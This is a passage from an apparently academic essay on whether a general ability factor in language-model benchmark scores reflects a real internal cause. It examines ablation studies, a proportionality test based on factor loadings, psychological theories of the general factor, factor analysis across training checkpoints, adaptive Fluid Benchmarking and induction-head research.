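Single neurons and attention heads usually respond to several unrelated features, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. If one neuron responds both to carrying a digit and to dates, ablating it will affect how the model handles both. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would conclude that it was an arithmetic neuron. Whole layers are too coarse to avoid this problem. The patterns of the J-space, which spread over many neurons, are one attempt to find better units.

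The replacement value also matters. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never arises on real text, so the resulting errors may come from that unusual state rather than from losing the component's function. The same ambiguity arises with alcohol and IQ scores, but with a language model it is at least practical to compare several replacement values, ablate other components of the same size, and test tasks that should be unaffected.

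Networks can also compensate for a removed part, so a small loss does not prove that the part did little in the intact model.

### Whether the evidence supports realism about reasoning

Freiesleben doubts that interpretability research can yet support realism about reasoning, because the mechanisms it has found are narrow. Besides Paris and addition, he mentions a known representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. He accepts that such findings partly support realism but places the burden of proof on the realist, because inferring from behaviour that an attribute exists requires particularly strong evidence.

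He also considers a weaker realism, which identifies a capability with the behaviour itself. He rejects it because behaviours do not generally cause one another. A model's answers on reasoning tasks may be associated with its answers on social tasks without causing them.

The swap of France for China suggests a way past this second argument. The researchers changed one representation, and four answers changed together because they all depended on it. This common cause was inside the model, rather than a behaviour or a quantity inferred from scores. But it represented a country, so the result is as narrow as the ones about Paris, and Freiesleben's main objection still applies.

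The experiments on whole abilities challenge the main objection more strongly. Both the language units and the neurons for formal reasoning affect many tasks, so researchers can now intervene on more than narrow behaviours. But they haven't yet found the robust mapping that he asks for. AlKhamissi's and Jamaa's reasoning units mostly did no better than the controls. Han's neurons did, but they fall into separate sets for formal, physical and social reasoning that overlap little, and a model can do much of its formal reasoning without the selected neurons. This fits realism about several more specific abilities better than realism about reasoning as a single ability. Suppressing the J-space affects multi-step inference across many topics, but the J-space holds whatever concepts a task requires, so it may be a resource that reasoning uses rather than the ability itself.

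Test realism also requires that differences in the attribute cause differences in scores, so the attribute has to come in degrees. Most of these experiments compare an intact model with a damaged one, which shows that accuracy falls when a component stops working normally. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, but differences between fuel pumps explain little about which cars are faster. To show that a component contains an ability in the realist's sense, an experimenter would have to strengthen and weaken the component in steps and find that accuracy on varied reasoning tasks rises and falls with it.

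## Testing whether internal changes act through the general factor

Suppose an experimenter weakens one component of model A, and the model's scores on several benchmarks fall. The component might carry whatever the general factor measures, or it might affect each benchmark separately. Factor loadings help distinguish these possibilities because they predict the relative sizes of the losses under the first one.

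### The proportionality test

In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) distinguish two models that researchers often conflate. In a basic factor model, one latent variable accounts for the correlations among the scores. A structural factor model also requires that outside influences affect the scores only through that variable, and that the scores have no effects of their own. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the general factor accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the language models' total scores, which supports the basic model but does not establish the structural one.

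The structural model has a consequence that researchers can test without observing the latent variable. Let Z = 1 if the experimenter ablates the component and Z = 0 if not. In the common factor model, the score on test i is λ_i θ + e_i. If Z affects the scores only through θ, the average of e_i is the same in both conditions. The average change in the score is therefore

ΔX_i = λ_i Δθ

For another test j, ΔX_j = λ_j Δθ. Multiplying the first equation by λ_j and the second by λ_i makes both right-hand sides equal to λ_i λ_j Δθ, so

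λ_i ΔX_j = λ_j ΔX_i

for every pair of tests. In other words, the loss on each test divided by its loading should always give the same number, which is the change in θ.

The table applies this to two imaginary components, P and Q. Losses are in standard deviations.

| Test | Loading | Loss without P | Loss ÷ loading | Loss without Q | Loss ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
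| Science | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating P has the same effect as lowering θ by half a standard deviation. Ablating Q does not, because 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 are not equal.

Z can be any variable, including a later outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used survival as Z to test the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire of five statements. Researchers usually add up the answers because one factor fits them well. If a single latent satisfaction accounted for the link between the answers and survival, people who died within four years should have differed from survivors on each statement in proportion to its loading. Agreement with four of the statements predicted lower mortality, with risk ratios of 0.72 to 0.85, but agreement with the fifth, about changing almost nothing if you could live your life over, predicted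 almost no difference (0.98). With data from 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural model with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

The theorem concerns averages over many examinees, so an experimenter would apply it directly by ablating a matching component in a random half of a collection of models. To apply it to A alone, the experimenter must also assume a form of local homogeneity, namely that A's scores respond to θ with the loadings estimated across models. If the test fails in A, the component may affect scores without acting through θ, or A's loadings may differ from the collection's.

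### A version that needs no loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also propose a statistical test for cases with at least three conditions, such as an intact model and two different ablations. If both ablations act only through one latent variable, the losses on different tests should be in the same ratios under both ablations.

Han and colleagues' results clearly fail this test. Ablating their formal-reasoning neurons mainly harmed formal tasks, and ablating their language neurons mainly harmed language tasks. If both ablations had acted only through a shared latent variable, the same loadings would have determined the losses, and the same type of task would have lost more in both cases. At least one of these sets of neurons therefore acts through something other than a shared latent variable.

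The second test checks a weaker condition than the first, although VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present the two conditions as equivalent. Suppose an experimenter ablates half of component Q, with losses of 0.225, 0.025 and 0, and then all of it, with losses of 0.45, 0.05 and 0. The losses are in the same ratios both times, so Q passes the second test, even though its effects have little to do with the loadings. The second test can reject the hypothesis of a single route, but it can't show that the route is the general factor.

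### When the losses fit

A component that does nothing always passes the test, because zero losses satisfy the equation. General damage is a more serious problem, because a model that can no longer follow instructions will score lower on every benchmark, whether or not its reasoning has changed. AlKhamissi and colleagues' ablation of language units is an extreme case of such damage.

If general damage lowered every score equally, the losses would not match the loadings exactly, but the difference could be hard to detect. Equal losses with the same total as P's would be 0.38 standard deviations on each test, instead of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30. Suppose each benchmark has 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of scores across models is 10 percentage points, and the ablation changes the result on 10 per cent of the questions. The standard error of each loss is then about 1 point, or 0.1 standard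 deviations, which is larger than the difference between the equal loss and P's loss on any of the tests. Ten times as many questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.03.

Tests with low loadings would make the two explanations easier to tell apart. On a test with a loading of 0.1, lowering θ by half a standard deviation should lower the score by only 0.05, while the general damage in this example would lower it by 0.38. Nearly all common benchmarks have high loadings, but Burnell and colleagues found that predicting ordinary text formed a separate factor from reasoning, so text prediction might work as a low-loading test.

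Researchers can also measure the damage directly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) examines steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Its evaluation covers fluency, relevance to the instructions, and accuracy on MMLU. In a small Gemma model, weak steering sometimes raised MMLU accuracy, and reversing the direction removed some of these gains or turned them into losses, so the gains were not just a generic effect of a small disturbance. Reversing the intervention would also be a useful check on P. If P carries θ, strengthening it should raise all three scores in the ratio 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.6, which general damage could not do.

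The ability to follow instructions might also be part of the general factor. If the models in a collection differ greatly in this ability, the differences will contribute to θ, and damaging the ability in one model could produce losses that fit the loadings. The component would then act through the general factor, as the experimenter claimed, but it would be a mistake to call that factor reasoning.

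### Ceilings and the choice of scale

The units of a score don't affect the result as long as the loadings and the losses use the same ones. Doubling all the scores on one benchmark doubles both its loading and its loss, so the equation still holds. Transformations that stretch some parts of a scale more than others can change the result.

Suppose A scores 98 per cent on one benchmark and 70 per cent on another, the two have equal loadings on the log-odds scale, and an ablation lowers A's log odds of a right answer by 1 on both. A's accuracy falls to about 95 per cent on the first and 46 per cent on the second, so the loss in percentage points is about seven times as large on the second. Someone who used percentages might conclude that the ablated component hardly matters for the first benchmark, when the drop was small there because A was close to the ceiling.

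The choice of scale also affects the loadings, since Kearns's dominant factor disappeared when he transformed his scores. Before measuring any losses, researchers should therefore choose the scale on which the factor model fits best across models. If they try several scales afterwards and report the one that gives proportional losses, the fit will mean little.

### When the losses do not fit

Component Q fails the test, but this is weak evidence against a general factor. The residual for a capability test can include causes that affect only that capability test, such as a component that A uses only for arithmetic.

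VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's structural model excludes causes that affect a score without acting through θ, which seems too strict for benchmarks. If the people who run GSM8K started accepting answers in more formats, only GSM8K scores would rise, and that alone would refute the structural model. It is more useful to ask whether each component of a language model acts through θ. Most probably don't, and finding one that does would be an important discovery.

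A component can also act in both ways. If P carried θ and also helped to write down numbers, the losses might be 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30, and the test would fail because of arithmetic alone. With several latent variables, the equation becomes ΔX = ΛΔθ, where Λ is a table of loadings with one row per benchmark and one column per latent variable. This still restricts the possible losses if there are more benchmarks than latent variables. But two latent variables and three benchmarks leave only one restriction, so a convincing test would need many benchmarks.

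The loadings may also go out of date. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that a treatment that affects only some of the tests can change the factor structure once many people have had it. Similarly, if many developers adopted a training method that improved only mathematics and code, scores in those two subjects would become more closely correlated in later collections of models. Loadings estimated from older models could then be wrong for A.

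### Four explanations of a general factor

Even perfectly proportional losses would not prove that A contains a common cause. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of why test scores correlate, and these imply different effects of interventions.

In Spearman's account, θ is a real quantity and a common cause of all the test scores, with X_i = λ_i θ + e_i. Weakening whatever carries θ should lower each score in proportion to its loading λ_i, while weakening a cause in one residual e_i should affect only test i.

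**Sampling of many components.** Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no common cause is needed. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent components, which he called bonds, and each test uses some of them. If tests i and j use n_i and n_j components and share n_ij, and a score is the sum of the components that the test uses, the correlation between the tests is

r_ij = n_ij / √(n_i n_j)

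If each test draws its components at random, and test i uses a proportion p_i of them, the correlation between tests i and j becomes √(p_i p_j). A single factor with loadings of √p_i would produce exactly the same correlations. Three tests that used 81, 64 and 36 per cent of the components would have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* mentions how easily this kind of overlap produces a general factor.

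Thomson's model makes broad damage hard to interpret. If an experimenter weakens a random tenth of the components, the loss on each test is proportional to p_i. Each test's standard deviation is proportional to √p_i, so the loss in standard deviations is also proportional to √p_i, which is the test's loading on the general factor. Random damage could therefore produce losses of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30 standard deviations in a model with no common cause.

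Weakening a single component that all three tests use would instead lower each raw score by the same amount. Measured in standard deviations, the loss would be larger on tests with fewer components, so reading, which has the lowest loading, would lose 1.5 times as much as arithmetic. Evidence for a common cause would therefore require a small component whose removal lowers scores in proportion to the loadings, and by much more than random damage of the same size.

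**Mutual growth.** In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, the growth of ability i is

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

where the sum is over the other abilities. Here x_i is the current level of the ability, a_i is its growth rate, K_i is the limit it would reach alone, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j.

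Suppose there are three abilities, every M_ij is 0.2, and the limits K_i vary independently across examinees with equal variance. Each pair of final abilities then correlates at 0.5, even though nothing affects all three directly. Raising one limit by 1 before development raises that final ability by 1.11 and each of the others by 0.28. In a trained model whose weights no longer change, weakening arithmetic would not change reading performance unless the reading test required arithmetic. Any mutual effect would appear only with further training.

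**Overlapping processes.** Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They argued that tests draw on both general executive processes, such as controlling attention, and processes specific to words, numbers or space. An examinee needs enough of each kind to solve an item, so the probability of success is a product:

P = Π_d 1/(1 + exp(−(S_d − b_d)))

Here S_d is a weighted sum of the processes that the item uses in domain d, and b_d is how much the item demands of that domain. Suppose an examinee has a 50 per cent chance of meeting an item's executive demands and a 90 per cent chance of meeting its verbal ones, so the chance of success is 45 per cent. Raising the verbal chance to 100 per cent adds only 5 percentage points, but raising the executive chance to 90 per cent adds 36. Many tests depend on executive processes, so their scores correlate, although no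 single process has to be part of every test.

| Explanation | Weakening one component of a trained model | Training a copy of the model on arithmetic only |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Losses in proportion to the loadings if the component carries θ | Other tests improve only if the training changes θ |
| Sampling | Losses on exactly the tests that use the component | Tests that share the trained components improve |
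| Mutual growth | Loss on one ability | Arithmetic improves first and other abilities follow |
| Overlapping processes | Losses on many tests for an executive process, largest where it is the bottleneck | Tests that share the trained processes improve |

These explanations were developed for people, and applying them to language models assumes that heads or neurons correspond to bonds or processes. They could all be wrong for language models. If extra training compute strengthens many separate components at once, scale alone could produce a general factor across models without any of these mechanisms inside them.

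### Cognitive training in people

Psychologists can train a healthy person's working memory, though they can't ablate it. Protzko (2016), in *Effects of cognitive training on the structure of intelligence*, argues that the most important use of such training is to test the causal structure of intelligence. In the usual hierarchical model, general intelligence affects narrower abilities such as memory, and these affect test scores. Effects in this model run only in that direction, so improving memory cannot improve general intelligence. If a training programme raises only memory scores, the result is what the model predicts, and it doesn't show that general intelligence can't be raised in some other way.

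Protzko later reported results from a training study of this kind. Memory training raised latent memory ability by 0.149 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.089 to 0.208), and reasoning training raised latent reasoning ability by 0.051 (0.007 to 0.095). Neither gain spread to other abilities or to the general factor, and both had disappeared a year after the training ended.

These results fit the hierarchical model, but they are weak evidence against mutual growth. In the three-ability example, each of the other abilities gained a quarter as much as the one whose limit rose. A quarter of 0.149 is about 0.04, and the confidence intervals extend 0.04 to 0.06 on either side of the estimates, so a study of this precision could easily miss a gain that small. The gains may also not have lasted long enough for other abilities to benefit.

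Gains in test scores can also mislead. *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg, 2015) warns that factors that play only a minor role in test scores can dominate improvements in them. For example, people might learn a strategy that works only on one type of puzzle. Because some of the training closely resembled the final tests, Protzko tried to avoid this problem by estimating effects on latent abilities. A language model trained on arithmetic might likewise learn mainly how to present its answers, which could raise its scores on other benchmarks with the same format.

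### Components shared across tasks

Three of the four explanations could involve components that serve many tests, so researchers have some reason to measure how much the components used for different tasks overlap. An early study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model reads a sentence that mentions Matthew and Robert and stops just before naming the person Robert gave a ring to. The correct continuation is "Matthew". In the second, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and must give the colour of one of them.

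In both tasks, some attention heads detect a repeated word and other heads use this to decide which earlier word to copy. The model uses the repetition to work out which word to avoid in the names task and where to look in the colours task. Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 were important for both. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the names task, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the colours task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism, partly because the intervention improved performance instead of damaging it. But both tasks consist of choosing a word to copy, so the mechanism is much narrower than a general factor.

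A model can use the same component for two tasks without using the same method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the components that mattered most for six tasks, including addition, logic, the names task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They analysed whole attention heads and layers of neurons, and then individual neurons. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost when they ablated that task's components with the average accuracy lost when they ablated the components of each of the other five tasks.

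With heads and layers, a task's own components mattered only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than the other tasks' components, depending on how the components were selected. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were important for all six tasks. Fourteen were entire layers of neurons and three were heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that such components do general-purpose work that every task needs.

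A component of this kind may contribute nothing to the general factor. If every model has an equally good version of it, it causes no differences between models, even though ablating it in any one model would lower all of that model's scores.

Thomson's formula can be used to compare the overlap inside models with the correlations across them. For two tasks with the same number of components, the predicted correlation is the proportion they share. Han and colleagues found an average overlap of 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in the two sets combined. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about 6 per cent of their neurons, which predicts a correlation of about 0.06. One of Li and Subramani's methods gave an average overlap of 56 per cent for heads and layers on the same measure. Two sets of equal size with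 that overlap share about 72 per cent of their components, which predicts a correlation of about 0.72.

The second figure is close to the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found between tests, but this agreement is not good evidence for Thomson's explanation. His formula predicts a correlation near zero if the researcher counts small units and almost exactly 0.73 if they count larger ones, and it doesn't specify which to count. It also requires components that vary independently across models, which nobody has checked. Han's 3.0 per cent might underestimate the total overlap, because it covers only the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. That figure is still about 60 times the overlap expected from choosing that many neurons at random from the whole network.

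Other recent measurements suggest that tasks share components unevenly, whereas random sampling would spread the sharing evenly. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) studies four tasks in two models that process both images and text, and finds that shared neurons are concentrated in a few combinations of tasks, mostly ones that include answering questions about images. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating the components for facts about countries left accuracy on most other tasks near 100 per cent, but ablating those for changing the forms of verbs lowered accuracy on every task, to as little as 62 to 73 per cent. This unevenness fits overlapping processes better than a random draw of components, though these studies cover too few tasks to be conclusive.

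Shared answer formats can exaggerate the overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that some attention heads are used in both a symbolic task and a similar task in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may combine the evidence in both tasks or may only help produce the answer. The same problem would arise with any group of multiple-choice benchmarks.

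### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare the effects of internal interventions with factor loadings estimated across language models, although a limited search could have missed one. De Varda and colleagues (2026) study whether overlap between circuits predicts a model's accuracy on arithmetic in digits and in words. This connects internals with scores, but it concerns tasks within a model.

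Han and colleagues have already measured the losses on each of 46 tasks when they ablated the neurons selected for each of the others. Their six models are too few to estimate loadings for those tasks, but researchers could run the same tasks on a hundred or more openly available models from many families, leaving out close relatives of the ablated models. They could then check whether any ablation produces losses in proportion to the loadings, and whether random ablations of the same size do too. Ablating the neurons selected for a single task is unlikely to produce this pattern, because the effects were so specific. The few neurons selected for several domains would be better candidates, and researchers could both weaken and strengthen them.

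## Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one model

If the individual is a whole training run, θ can change, and the scores of the run's checkpoints are repeated measurements of one individual, like the daily scores in the COGITO study. Researchers can also repeat a run with one thing changed, which they can't do with a person's upbringing.

### Public series of checkpoints

Much of this research uses Pythia, a suite of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters that the non-profit EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text. Each run took 143,000 steps, each of which updated the weights after processing about 2.1 million tokens. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints per run: the initial weights, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step.

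A single run per size can't show how much the results depend on the random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and which texts go into each batch.

The table lists several public series of checkpoints. For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and the LLM360 project's Amber and K2, it counts only the checkpoints that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues tested in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), so the full series may be longer.

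| Series | Parameters | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 10 | 154 |
| PolyPythias, with the five original runs | 14 million to 410 million | 50 | 154 |
| GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues | 124 million and 355 million | 10 | 600 |
| MultiBERTs | One size | 25, of which 5 have intermediate checkpoints | 28 |
| OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2 | 83 and 94 tested |
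| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1 | 73 tested |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1 | 61 tested |

Newer runs are much longer. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports scores for 54 checkpoints of a run. By the last checkpoint, the run had processed 4.19 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as a Pythia run.

### A training run as a time series

A researcher could apply P-technique to the benchmark scores from one training run, treating each checkpoint as a day. But most benchmark scores rise during training, and shared growth can look like a general factor, as it did in the COGITO data.

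Suppose a training run has ten checkpoints, numbered t = 1 to 10, and its scores on two benchmarks both equal t plus noise. The noise has variance 1 and is independent across checkpoints and benchmarks. The numbers 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, which the two scores share, so the scores correlate at about 8.25/(8.25 + 1) = 0.89. With five such benchmarks, the first principal component would explain about 91 per cent of the variance.

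The change in each score from one checkpoint to the next is 1 plus the difference between two noise terms. Only the noise varies from step to step, and the changes in the two scores have a correlation of 0. The correlation of 0.89 reflects the improvement in both scores over the run, and isn't evidence that a checkpoint with an unusually good score on one benchmark will also do unusually well on the other.

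Other processes can produce almost the same correlation between the scores.

| What the two scores have in common | Correlation of the scores | Correlation of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| A steady rise of 1 point per checkpoint | 0.89 | 0 |
| The same rise, plus a shared fluctuation with a variance of 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| No steady rise, but a jump of 10 points halfway through | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Analysing changes between checkpoints distinguishes the first two rows, but it doesn't remove every effect of shared timing. In the last row, a single event produces the whole correlation of 0.83. Two abilities that happened to appear between the same two checkpoints would give this result even if they were otherwise unrelated.

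Changes also contain more noise than scores do. In the example, the noise in each change has a variance of 2, and successive changes correlate at −0.5 because they share a checkpoint. With nine changes, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.4, so a researcher couldn't reliably tell a correlation of 0 from one of 0.50. About 150 changes would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

That calculation assumes that the noise at one checkpoint is unrelated to the noise at the next. In a real run, each checkpoint's weights develop from the previous one's, so a departure from the trend may persist. If departures on each of two benchmarks correlate at ρ from one checkpoint to the next, and this correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, n checkpoints are worth about

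n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

unrelated ones for judging whether the two benchmarks are related. For 154 checkpoints and a ρ of 0.95, this is about 8.

Checkpoint scores are also dependent because every checkpoint is tested on the same items. *ZGCM-1* uses only 50 items for GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark, so one item changes the score by two points. For a model that gets about half the items right, the standard error from the choice of items is about 7 points. *ZGCM-1* averages scores over five neighbouring checkpoints, which reduces the noise specific to each checkpoint but not the error from the items they share.

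The spacing of the checkpoints also affects the results of a factor analysis. Only 11 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so an analysis of the full series would mostly describe the later part of training. To limit computation, van der Wal and colleagues tested a subset of 27, of which 12 come from the first 1,000 steps. An analysis of that subset would give the beginning of training much more weight.

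Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) seem to have come closest to publishing a factor analysis of a training run, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They recorded how well each checkpoint predicted 10,000 tokens from different texts, then applied principal component analysis. When they plotted the first two components, the path of each model with more than one layer turned sharply early in training. But they analysed several models together and did not remove trends, so the components mix growth within runs with differences between models.

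Researchers have removed time trends when comparing released models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) subtracts the effect of release date from each benchmark's scores before fitting factors, and the factors still correlate strongly. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, all the correlations between benchmarks stay positive after a similar correction. These results concern differences between models, so they don't show whether a general factor would remain within a single training run.

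### Whether early and late checkpoints are the same individual

Removing the trend does not make a run stationary, because developers sometimes change the training data or settings partway through. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a run with five stages. The second adds question-and-answer and instruction data, the third adds records of multi-step tasks, and the last two lengthen the text the model can process at once. A correlation across all five stages would partly reflect these scheduled changes.

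Faults in training can also make scores move together. Two of the fifty PolyPythias runs, both at the largest size, had spikes in their training loss and sudden drops in accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. Anyone who analysed only one of these runs might find a strong general factor, mostly because the fault had lowered scores on many tasks at once.

Each checkpoint's weights come from the previous checkpoint's, which is a good reason to call them stages of one individual. Their answers link them less clearly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. If two checkpoints chose the same option on 62.5 per cent of four-option questions, and chance agreement was 25 per cent, kappa would be (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.5.

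Between about steps 1,000 and 10,000, a checkpoint agreed with its own run's final answers about as much as finished models that differed only in their seeds agreed with each other (about 0.5 in both cases). Agreement with the final answers then rose for the rest of the run. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the figures might differ for larger models.

For measurement, it matters whether a test works the same way throughout the run. *No Second Run* (2026) tests checkpoints on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, under several testing procedures. Both the scores and the ranking of the procedures change during training. Because early checkpoints are worse at following instructions, the researchers also fine-tuned copies of the checkpoints before some comparisons, and gave the early ones two passes through the fine-tuning data instead of one. The extra pass may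 be fairer to early checkpoints, but it could also account for part of the difference in scores between early and later checkpoints.

An early and a late checkpoint can belong to one individual even when a test measures different things in each. Similarly, a child who fails a written arithmetic test because she can't yet read is the same person a year later, but the rise in her score is poor evidence of how much arithmetic she has learned.

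### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues measure training progress with a method from educational testing in which stronger examinees receive harder questions. Their item response function is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is an item's difficulty, as in the Rasch model, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with θ near that difficulty. The method, called Fluid Benchmarking, has three steps.

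1. **Estimate the items.** They estimated a and b for every item from the scores of 102 finished models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They left out the models they planned to test and those models' relatives.
2. **Choose questions.** They gave each checkpoint the item with the most information at its current estimated θ, and updated the estimate after each answer. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), so it is highest when the item discriminates well and the checkpoint has an even chance of solving it.
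3. **Report θ.** After a fixed number of items, the final estimate of θ replaces the percentage of right answers.

If a is 1, an item whose difficulty equals the checkpoint's θ has an information of 0.25. An item three units harder has about 0.045, so it would take five or six such items to provide the same information.

They tested checkpoints of OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Amber, K2 and two Pythia models. The table gives averages for 100 items per benchmark.

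| Method | Error in predicted rank | Total variation | Rank correlation with training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| θ estimated from random items | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

The rank error is the error in predicting a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that targets the same capability, as MMLU and a science test called ARC Challenge do. Total variation is the sum of all the rises and falls between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the run, so lower values mean a smoother curve.

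Estimating θ accounted for most of the improvement in rank prediction, and adapting the questions accounted for most of the reduction in variation. Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 per 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 under random selection. Smoother scores would be especially useful for analysing changes between checkpoints, where noise is the main difficulty.

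These comparisons have limits. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice the 10.2 for 500 random items, although more items should reduce noise. A likely reason is that total variation is divided by the net change, which is close to zero when a run barely improves on a benchmark. The rank correlation is higher for methods that report steady improvement, so a method that correctly detected a lost ability would score lower. Because most scores rise during training, ranks on one benchmark could predict ranks on another even if the two measure different capabilities.

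The method assumes a strong form of homogeneity, in which each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every checkpoint of every run as it has across the 102 finished models. This assumption matters more for adaptive tests than for ordinary ones. An early checkpoint may receive only easy items and a late one only hard items, so their scores can be compared only through the estimated item parameters. If an unfamiliar answer format made the easy items harder for early checkpoints than for weak finished models, Fluid Benchmarking would underestimate θ early in training and exaggerate the later growth.

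A broader version of this assumption failed when Hofmann and colleagues initially fitted a single θ across all six benchmarks. During Amber's training, its estimated θ rose on the items chosen from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, even though its performance on that benchmark fell. The statistical model had emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend across models, so a structure that described differences between models gave the wrong direction of change within this run. Fitting each benchmark separately avoided this error, but it doesn't establish that the items within a benchmark behave the same way throughout training.

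Researchers could test the assumption by looking for differential item functioning between early checkpoints and finished models with the same estimated θ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines a similar question about item parameters in different languages. It warns that matching on ability is difficult when language affects overall performance, and training stage could cause the same difficulty.

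### The order in which abilities appear

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that skills reach fixed levels of accuracy in much the same order during training across several model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, even when the training data differ. Tasks with similar internal representations also tend to have similar learning curves, so researchers can predict the curve for a new combination of skills without testing it.

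*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes and finds that some abilities appear suddenly, at unpredictable times, when a model learns an attention pattern that the task needs. This is compatible with abilities appearing in a consistent order. Copying could come before arithmetic in every run, even if arithmetic appears at step 20,000 in one run and step 90,000 in another.

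An average over seeds can hide such jumps. If each of ten runs goes from 0 to 100 per cent on a task at a different checkpoint, their average rises by 10 points at a time, although no run improves gradually.

Seeing two changes happen in a regular order is also weak evidence that the first causes the second. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively occupy. In three Pythia models, the number fell by 50 to 90 per cent within the first 256 steps and then partly recovered. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, the drop came about 49,000 steps before the model could do a logical deduction task. But the number reached its lowest point in the same early window for all seven benchmarks, so the drop alone can't explain why logical deduction appeared when it did.

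### Induction heads

Olsson and colleagues came closer to establishing a cause. They studied induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They proposed that these heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 early in training and about 0.4 later. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.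 Most of the rise occurred between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads also formed.

The models' new errors fit this explanation. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier in the text, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

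Such coincidences could still have another cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model might learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which could enable both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning. This is the shared jump from the worked example, and even a strong correlation within that window could not rule it out.

They therefore changed the architecture. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which gives each token information about the one before it. In the altered models, each head could mix in this information by itself, so even a one-layer model could form induction heads. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had not done before, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. This is good evidence that access to the previous token matters for in-context learning. It is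 weaker evidence about induction heads specifically, because the change could also help any other mechanism that uses the previous token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations of heads in trained models. In small models consisting only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper has no ablations for its largest models, and it describes the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in those models as only correlational.

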